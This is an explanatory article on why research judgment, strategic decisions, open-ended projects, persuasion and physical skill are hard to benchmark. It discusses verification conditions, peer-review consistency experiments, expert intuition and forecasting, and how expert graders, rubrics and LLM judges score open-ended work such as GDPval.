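# AI capabilities that resist benchmarking: research judgment, tacit skill and open-ended work

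## What a benchmark needs, and which abilities do not supply it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every system. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence for how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. But several abilities that matter a great deal for AI's effect on the world do not fit this format. These include choosing which research question to work on, judging a strategy, carrying out a loosely defined project over weeks, changing the mind of someone who never signed up for a study, and repairing a machine. To assess these abilities, researchers have to use substitutes such as expert graders, forecasting tournaments or field experiments.

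### One test item from start to finish

A school arithmetic problem might ask how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and handing out 50. The correct answer, 34, is the *ground truth*, the answer or outcome against which a tester scores a response. The tester gives the problem to a language model, and a short program extracts the final number from the reply and awards one point if it is 34 and zero otherwise. This check takes almost no effort, so the tester can repeat it with a thousand different problems and report the share the model got right.

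A benchmark needs many items to measure a model's success rate precisely. If the true rate is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of the measured score (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model that solves 80% of the problems, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 10 items and 1.3 points with 1,000. A test with 1,000 items can therefore reliably distinguish an 80% model from a 70% model, but a test with 10 cannot.

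GSM8K's makers designed this widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the word problems serve as a *proxy*, something measurable that testers score in its place. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K as the worked example in *Measuring what Matters*, their review of 445 language-model benchmarks. They judge it generally valid for grade-school maths, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

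Even a test this simple can mislead, for example through *contamination*, when test answers appear in a model's training data or search results. Models did markedly worse on new problems written in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, keeps its records of model answers behind a CAPTCHA to stop web crawlers from collecting them for training data.

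A model's score also depends on the setup around it. A *scaffold* is the program that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. In the original GSM8K tests, the model had a calculator, and a tester who leaves it out may get a different score from the same model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the results Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for all models. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting instructions or allowing more attempts. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Any score also needs a point of comparison, usually a *human baseline*, which is the score of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review included one.

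### Four conditions

The pencil problem makes a good test item because of four properties that have little to do with the cleverness of its author.

A benchmark needs a checkable outcome, meaning that someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded and competent judges will agree. The outcome must also be known soon. If an answer took five years to confirm, the tester would be grading models that had long since gone out of use. Trials must be cheap because, by the formula above, halving the error takes four times as many of them. That is easily affordable at a cent per trial but prohibitively expensive at a thousand dollars. Finally, the tester needs permission to run the trials. Nobody objects when a model gets a sum wrong, but customers, patients, voters and the owners of online platforms may well object if a tester experiments on them.

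The first three conditions resemble a list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about training AI systems. The essay claims that a task becomes easier to train for as its solutions become easier to verify objectively, quickly, many at a time and with little noise. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimize for. Developers can therefore train hardest on the abilities that testers can score, and scores may rise faster than related abilities that nobody scores.

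An experiment in the same paper illustrates what happens when the conditions weaken. The researchers asked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple took ten days to approve it. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had decided. Apple's rules reserved some steps for a human, and the researchers stopped their two rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Apple's approval was also only a rough check on the outcome, since the approved app has a sound switch that does nothing. One success in one full attempt is good evidence that an agent can do the job with little help, but very poor evidence of how often it would succeed. Other projects cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at roughly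 $20,000 for one in which the AI company Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

Benchmark designers favour tasks that meet these conditions. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, while only 13.0% used any human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped examples from 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, onto a US government catalogue of occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort fell on computing and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management work accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. They estimate that this work is 88% digital, so physical obstacles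 do not explain its small share. Legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. AI researchers may also favor programming because they know it better than management and because better programming tools help with many other kinds of work. The counts also depend on sorting by a language model, which human annotators agreed with about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 examples.

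### Five abilities that fall short

*Research taste* is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *Strategic judgment* is skill at choosing a course of action when information is incomplete and other people will respond, as a chief executive or a diplomat must. *Long open-ended projects* take days or weeks and start without a complete specification, so part of the work is deciding what the finished thing should be. *Real-world persuasion* means changing what people believe or do in ordinary life, outside a survey. *Physical competence* is skill at working with material things, either by controlling a robot or by guiding a person who does the work.

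The table sets each ability, as people use it in the world, against the four conditions.

| Ability | Checkable outcome | Short delay | Low cost per trial | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Fails: experts often disagree about which ideas are good | Fails: months to years | Fails: trying an idea takes staff and computing power | Mostly met |
| Strategic judgment | Fails: luck and rivals' moves blur the result | Fails: often years | Fails: a bad decision does real damage | Fails: few organisations will hand over a real decision for a test |
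| Long open-ended projects | Partly met: the parts may pass tests, but overall quality needs an expert reader | Fails: days to weeks | Fails: often hundreds or thousands of dollars | Partly met: platforms and clients set limits |
| Real-world persuasion | Partly met: a donation is easy to count, the reason for it is not | Partly met: replies come at once, lasting changes of mind do not | Partly met: messages are cheap, large field samples are not | Fails: the people concerned have not agreed to take part |
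| Physical competence | Mostly met: the repaired machine runs or it does not | Mostly met: minutes to hours | Fails: equipment, breakages, resetting the scene | Partly met: safety rules apply |

These entries are judgments of degree, and several are debatable, but the abilities clearly fall short on different requirements. Money would solve much of the problem with benchmarking physical competence. It would help far less with strategic judgment, because even a tester with an unlimited budget would have to wait for results and would not know how much of a good result was luck.

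Much of the skill in the table is also *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009), first published in the 1960s, starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot explain how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) adds the example of cycling. To correct a tilt, a cyclist must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and memorising it does not stop a beginner from falling off. Polanyi held that science depends on the same kind of knowledge, and that no rules can account for how a researcher finds a good idea for starting an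 inquiry.

An ability that rests on tacit knowledge can still be tested. A cyclist who cannot explain balance still stays upright, and anyone can see it within seconds. Polanyi thought that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, which would include the arithmetic in the pencil problem. But if experts cannot say what makes a research problem promising, nobody can turn their judgment into a complete marking scheme, and the tester has to rely on the eventual outcome or on the experts' verdicts. A tacit skill therefore becomes hard to benchmark mainly when one of the other conditions also fails, as it may when the outcome of a research programme takes a decade to arrive.

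### Why the gap has come to matter

The limits of the test format mattered little while AI systems still failed most hard tests, because a low score was informative whatever the test left out. They mattered more as benchmarks reached *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score too similarly for a benchmark to distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes this as a loss of discriminative power.

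GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was released at the end of 2023. Its makers paid experts to write the questions and to try one another's, to make sure that, for example, the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. GPQA stayed hard for AI models for about two years, until the winter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete. In early 2026, the leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in its suite, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). The EvalEval Coalition (2026) compared the spread in scores among top models with the measurement error on 60 text benchmarks that major developers report, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

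A saturated test no longer shows what a system cannot do. It also doesn't show how far the measured progress extends beyond the test, so people who accept the same scores can still disagree about that. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, even across fields that seem to have little in common. Some general ability may drive them all, in which case research taste and strategic judgment have probably been improving too, unmeasured. Or developers may be raising the scores separately by buying training data for one field after another, in which case an ability that nobody can score could lag far behind. Epoch AI leaves the question open. The answer affects, among other things, forecasts of how fast AI could speed up AI research, in which research taste plays a large part.

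Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate ability when training closely resembled the test, and understate it when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. Difficulty in scoring an ability is not evidence that AI systems have it or lack it.

### A matter of degree

None of the entries in the table is permanent. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that an expert can finish in several hours, that are easy to grade, and on which expert humans still outperform AI. It calls that recipe obsolete and advises designers to give up at least one of these properties.

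A program cannot grade an ordinary written proof by matching it against a stored answer, but experienced judges can mark one. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the human contestants. The evaluation relied on the judges' decades of practice in marking proofs, and it went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with law reviews and short-story contests. For its own collection of unsolved mathematics problems, it instead uses a program that can check a proposed solution without anyone already knowing the answer.

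The other conditions can also become easier to meet. Each trial costs less as computing gets cheaper. To address permission, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI developers to grant outside testers legal safe harbours, which would protect safety tests that otherwise break the terms of service. Delay is harder to reduce, because more money can't shorten the years it takes for a research direction to show its worth.

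Each such improvement raises the question of construct validity again, because what becomes measurable is often narrower than the ability people care about. At a staff meeting, Epoch AI researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right on the task, which people seem to finish in well under half an hour. The test is cheap, quick and easy to grade, and it is plausibly relevant to physical work. But if a model scored 100%, testers would know that it can follow an assembly manual and still know little about whether it could assemble the furniture.

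## Why judgment often has no answer key

Nobody can check whether a laboratory chose the right research programme, or whether a company was right to enter a new market, the way they can check the answer to a subtraction problem. There are five main reasons for this, and all of them can apply to a single decision.

### Outcomes that come years later

Some judgments have clear outcomes, but only after decades. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The full set of outcomes was not available until 2022 (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*). If a tester asked an AI model for a 25-year forecast now, the tester could not score it until the 2050s.

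Scientific ideas can also be slow to evaluate. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. A tester can avoid the wait by asking about ideas that have already been tested, but the model may have read about the outcomes in its training data, which would contaminate the test.

### The option nobody tried

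A manager who hires one of two candidates never learns how the other would have done. Even if the new employee does well, the choice may have been a mistake, because the other candidate might have done better. The problem is worse in politics because "there are no control groups in history," a phrase the Long Now Foundation (2007) quotes in its summary of Tetlock's work.

Tetlock's team explored how much this matters by rescoring the old forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage over other forecasters grew when the team assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when it assumed that there had been a nuclear war. The same forecasts could therefore make the specialists look more or less skilled, depending on events that did not happen but perhaps could have.

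Where experiments are possible, they solve this problem by showing the results of both choices. A company can test two versions of a web page by showing each to a random half of its visitors, but it can't test a merger this way because it can't both merge with a rival and stay independent.

### Too few decisions to separate skill from luck

Even quick and visible outcomes reveal little about skill if there are only a few of them. Suppose a strategist picks the better of two options 55% of the time, while a coin flip picks it 50% of the time. A tester wants to tell them apart with a two-sided 5% test, which mistakes a coin for something else only 5% of the time. The tester also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the strategist's skill. The standard formula gives the number of decisions required:

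n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

That would take 65 years at one major decision a month. Across 20 decisions, the coin would do at least as well as the strategist about 44% of the time. Greater skill takes far fewer decisions to detect, about 190 for someone who is right 60% of the time and about 50 for someone who is right 70% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each decision is clearly right or wrong, that the strategist's skill stays constant and that the decisions are independent. Often they aren't independent. A chief executive might make ten investments that all depend on interest rates staying low. If decisions come in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 2,200. Measuring how much each decision gained or lost could reduce the number, but not if one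 or two enormous successes dominate the total. Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking many questions that resolve soon.

### Experts who disagree

When outcomes are unavailable, evaluators can ask experts instead. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much experts agree about research by having two committees review the same papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's program chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers into two independent committees and had both review about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

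*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. This time the organisers copied each selected paper and randomly divided its reviewers and area chairs (who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions) between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did and had instructions to answer each set of reviews independently.

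| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews of the full process | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | about 49% | about 51% |

The random figures come from the acceptance rate. If two committees each accept a share p of the papers at random, they will disagree on 2p(1−p) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review process. The 2014 estimate of that share is less precise than the 2021 estimate because each committee in 2014 accepted only about 40 of the papers.

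Many of these papers were borderline, so the disagreement was often mild. Area chairs had marked which decisions could easily go up or down a level, and counting these near misses as agreement reduces the 2021 disagreement to 16.0%. When the organisers later showed chairs both sets of reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, 45% stood by the original decision and only 7% said the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

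The committees agreed especially little about the best work. One chose 29 papers for oral presentations or "spotlights", the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. The sample is small, and committees also consider how many people might be interested in a paper. Still, the result suggests that experts' labels are least reliable for telling an excellent idea from a good one, which is where they matter most for a test of research taste. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, even they disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time.

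One flaw in the 2021 experiment is that some authors put more effort into answering the friendlier committee. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher score, although the conference accepted just two of these.

No conference has published a third experiment of this kind. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead uses public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The estimate is 20–25%, close to the NeurIPS results. However, it depends on a statistical model that understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment with the usual four reviewers per paper.

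### A standard that nobody has stated

Experts may also disagree because they weigh criteria differently. The 2014 reviewers gave each paper one overall score from 1 to 10, but the guidelines asked them to consider technical quality, clarity, originality and significance. A reviewer who cares most about rigour and one who cares most about novelty can both follow these guidelines and give the same paper very different scores.

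Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the scoring was personal. Their model divides the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence call f "objective quality", but f would also include any prejudice that reviewers have in common.

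Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations, using the logarithm of citation counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

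That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. Accepted papers all scored fairly well, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the variables covers a narrow range. Citations are also only a proxy for value, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, and a careful paper on an unfashionable topic may get few. Reviewers gave a separate score for likely impact, which did correlate with citations among accepted papers, though weakly (0.16). Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers are both easier to review and more likely to be cited.

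Even predictions about hard facts are difficult to judge when their standards are unstated. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. The wording doesn't specify whether the system had to sustain that speed or only reach it briefly. Forecasting researchers therefore try to write questions that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what they mean. Tetlock's team found that some of its own questions failed this test, for example because it was unclear what counted as a "formally declared nuclear power".

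### How accurate are labels from experts who partly agree?

Testers often use expert labels as ground truth anyway, so it helps to know what a given level of agreement implies. Suppose two experts look at pairs of research proposals, say which of each pair is better, and agree 75% of the time. Assume that every pair has a right answer, that both experts are right with the same probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

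a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

The solution above one half is a = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.85, so each expert is right about 85% of the time. An AI judge that always picked the better proposal would therefore score only about 85% against one expert's labels. A judge as accurate as the experts would score 75%. A score of 80% would mean the judge was right about 92% of the time, provided its errors were also independent of the expert's.

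If the assumptions fail, the same 75% agreement can reflect different levels of accuracy. One expert might always be right and the other right 75% of the time. Or half of the pairs might be obvious and the other half so hard that both experts guess, so each is right only 75% of the time. NeurIPS's experience with borderline papers suggests that difficulty often varies in this way.

A shared bias is worse, because it can make a test rank a biased judge well above a perfect one. Suppose that in 20% of the pairs some irrelevant feature, such as a famous method in the title, leads both experts to the wrong answer, and that their errors on the other pairs are independent. If they still agree on 75% of all pairs, each is right only about 64% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 64% against one expert's labels, while a judge with the same bias and no other faults would score about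 84%.

Adding experts helps when their errors are independent. A majority vote among three independent experts who are each right 85% of the time is right about 94% of the time. But a vote among a hundred experts would still be wrong on every pair where they all share a bias toward the wrong answer. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about committees. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other, but both would choose badly.

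Agreement between reviewers does not show that they are right, which is a particular concern when AI systems do the reviewing. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for evaluating and revising papers, reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. The comparison included running the same model twice. Two runs of one model will share most of their biases, so high agreement between them is poor evidence that their decisions are correct.

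### When expert intuition deserves trust

Some experts are very accurate but cannot explain why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied professionals such as fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two nonetheless agreed on when to trust an expert.

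"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, in some cases using signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a price rise, the price would already have risen.

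Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand and did not wash between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out.

People can feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions, so confidence is no substitute for these conditions. Reputation isn't always reliable either. Klein's field mostly identifies experts by asking their colleagues, which works best if the colleagues have seen outcomes, as firefighters have. Expertise can also be patchy, or "fractionated". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher could have excellent intuitions about which training run will crash, where feedback takes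 hours, but poor ones about which research direction will matter in ten years.

Tetlock's study of political experts is the best-known evidence of what happens when the conditions are not met. He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over almost two decades. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome on a scale of 0 to 10, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big idea confidently.

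Kahneman and Klein take this to mean that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock and colleagues disagree, writing that the original study did not show that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps, and had no data on whether forecasting beyond about five years is futile. In the 25-year follow-up, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. The follow-up had small samples and rushed participants, so it is weak evidence about how far ahead experts can forecast, but it counts against the claim that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

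Where cues are weak, matching a human baseline is a low bar. An AI system that equals experts on such a task may have only the modest skill that a simple formula would provide. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

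### Verifier's law and the replies to it

A missing answer key makes training harder as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't work without a reliable checker. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues more generally that the ease of training an AI system on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is." His criteria for verifiability are a checkable outcome, checks that are quick, low-noise and use few resources, and the ability to rank solutions by quality, which lets a model learn from small improvements.

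Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes, checks and improves solutions. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A computer can check and compare any number of answers, so the system can keep searching for better ones. Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify. If he is right, benchmark scores will tend to overstate progress in judgment.

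The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" implies. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have trouble becoming popular. There are therefore few of them to compare with, and success on easy-to-verify benchmarks cannot by itself show that progress has been slower on tasks that are hard to verify.

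A task can also become easier to verify. Wei notes that checking is trivial once someone has written an answer key or a good set of software tests. *rethinking verifiability* adds that parts of a problem may be verifiable when the whole is not, and that an AI agent could create its own checks for those parts as it works. An agent on a research project could confirm that its code runs and its statistics are correct. These checks would make it a more reliable researcher, but they would not show whether its question was worth asking.

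Perhaps the most important reply is that skill may transfer, so that a model trained on mathematics and programming also gets better at choosing experiments or judging plans. Epoch AI has pointed out that benchmark scores tend to rise together across unrelated fields, which fits this view. The evidence is only indirect, because most of those benchmarks have clear answers. Evidence from humans is not especially encouraging either, since professionals who are skilled at one task are often unskilled at a closely related one, but AI models may not share that limitation.

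A direct test would be to train a model only on tasks with clear answers and compare its judgment before and after. Testers could use expert labels to detect a large enough improvement. If the experts were right 85% of the time and made independent errors, a model whose accuracy improved from 60% to 70% would see its agreement with their labels rise from about 57% to 64%, which a few thousand pairs would easily reveal. But agreement would also rise if the model had only learned to share the experts' biases. To rule that out, the testers would need at least some pairs with a known outcome.

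## Grading open-ended work with experts, rubrics and AI judges

Open-ended work has no answer key, so AI testers have adapted the methods that clients, editors and managers use to judge it. Testers can ask experts to compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them, have graders mark the work against a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria), or give either job to a language model. The same work can do well under one method and badly under another.

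### Blind comparison by experts

In a blind comparison, a model and a professional complete the same assignment, and a second professional judges which result is better without knowing who produced each one. The grader relies on their own sense of good work, so nobody has to put the standard into words. The model's score is either the share of comparisons it wins or the share it wins or ties.

OpenAI used this method for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks released in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of work. An average of five reviewers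 checked each task.

Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, each of which had taken the professionals about seven hours. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people from the relevant occupation graded each attempt. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Text-only tasks allow much larger samples. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 such tasks.

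Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original GDPval study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39.0%, not counting ties. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports scores both with and without ties.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 70.8%. If the graders' errors were independent, each grader was right about 82% of the time. Averaging nine comparisons per task removes much of that error, but it doesn't remove the effect of tastes that the graders share.

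Graders may also have a taste for polish. They liked Claude's layouts and GPT-5's accuracy, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told it to check its files carefully, including how they looked on the page, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares before that instruction, and a real client would mind those too, so rewarding polish isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. But the blinding was imperfect, since Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

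A win rate also doesn't distinguish narrow losses from disastrous ones. When a second group of experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

The person who writes a rubric decides in advance what good work contains and how many points each part is worth, and graders then mark one criterion at a time. Testers can measure agreement on each criterion separately, which shows them where the wording is unclear. Most of the work is in writing the criteria. GDP.pdf, a benchmark about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Testers can then reuse the criteria on every new model.

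Suppose a company wants a memo on whether to stay in its warehouse or move out before the lease ends. Two memos arrive, and a grader marks them against this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly recommends one option | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compares the five-year cost of both options | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names at least three risks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opens with a short summary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
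| Includes a chart of the costs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refers to the source documents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **7** |

Memo A overlooks a lease clause that imposes a large penalty for leaving early, so its cost comparison and its advice to move are both wrong. Memo B finds the clause and correctly advises the company to stay, but it discusses only that risk and has no chart. Even if graders agreed on every mark in the table, Memo A would still score three points higher, despite being the worse memo.

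An extra criterion worth 3 points for including the penalty would only produce a tie, at 10 out of 13 each. The rubric's author would have to make it worth more, or give no credit to a memo that misses the penalty. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the second approach in its version of a legal benchmark, where a single material hallucination (an important claim that the source documents do not support) reduces the score for the task to zero. Such rules work for errors the author foresees, but in open-ended work the main skill a tester wants to measure may be finding the clause that nobody mentioned.

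Rubrics can also reward length, because an answer that mentions more things has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it reports scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

### Language models as judges

A language model can compare two pieces of work or grade one against a rubric faster and more cheaply than an expert. It grades according to its instructions and, where they are incomplete, according to preferences it learned in training. Testers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts.

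OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. But it agreed with experts less on the work of strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. They recommend human graders and do not consider the automated one a full substitute.

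This kind of bias can matter more than the five-point gap. Suppose two models are equally good, so a fair judge would prefer each half the time. If a judge from the first model's family reverses one in ten of the verdicts that should have gone against that model, the first model wins 55% of the comparisons. Many leaderboards convert such results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, the bias gives the first model a lead of about 35 points, and running more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

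A panel of judges from different companies reduces the problem. Artificial Analysis uses three judges, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long business projects, and one of them gives each verdict. If only one of the three has the bias in the example, the advantage falls to about 12 points. But if all three favour their own families, a model from any other company is at a small disadvantage against models from those three companies.

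Judges may also prefer whichever answer they read first. In a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, Doroshenko lists a test of 27 models for this bias. The best model had an "order flip" rate of 19.8%, which the newsletter doesn't define but presumably means that swapping the two answers changed about a fifth of its verdicts. A tester can run every comparison in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie.

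Judges are also limited by what they can check. Artificial Analysis does not show its AA-Briefcase rubric judges the sources a piece of work cites. It tells them to grade a citation on whether it is present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation in the right format could pass. Polished presentation can also mislead models as well as people, and AA-Briefcase partly addresses this by judging presentation and quality of analysis in separate comparisons.

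### The same tasks with a different grader

Most people see GDPval results through GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis that uses the same 220 tasks but replaces the professional judges with AI ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the original resembles an open-world evaluation, in which people closely examine long pieces of work, while GDPval-AA is much more like an ordinary automated benchmark.

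Another difference is that GDPval-AA compares a model's work with other models' work, while the original compares it with a professional's. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. A rating therefore shows how often AI judges prefer a model's work to other models' work. It doesn't directly show whether the work is as good as a professional's, because the ratings would be the same if all the models were worse than the professionals or all were better.

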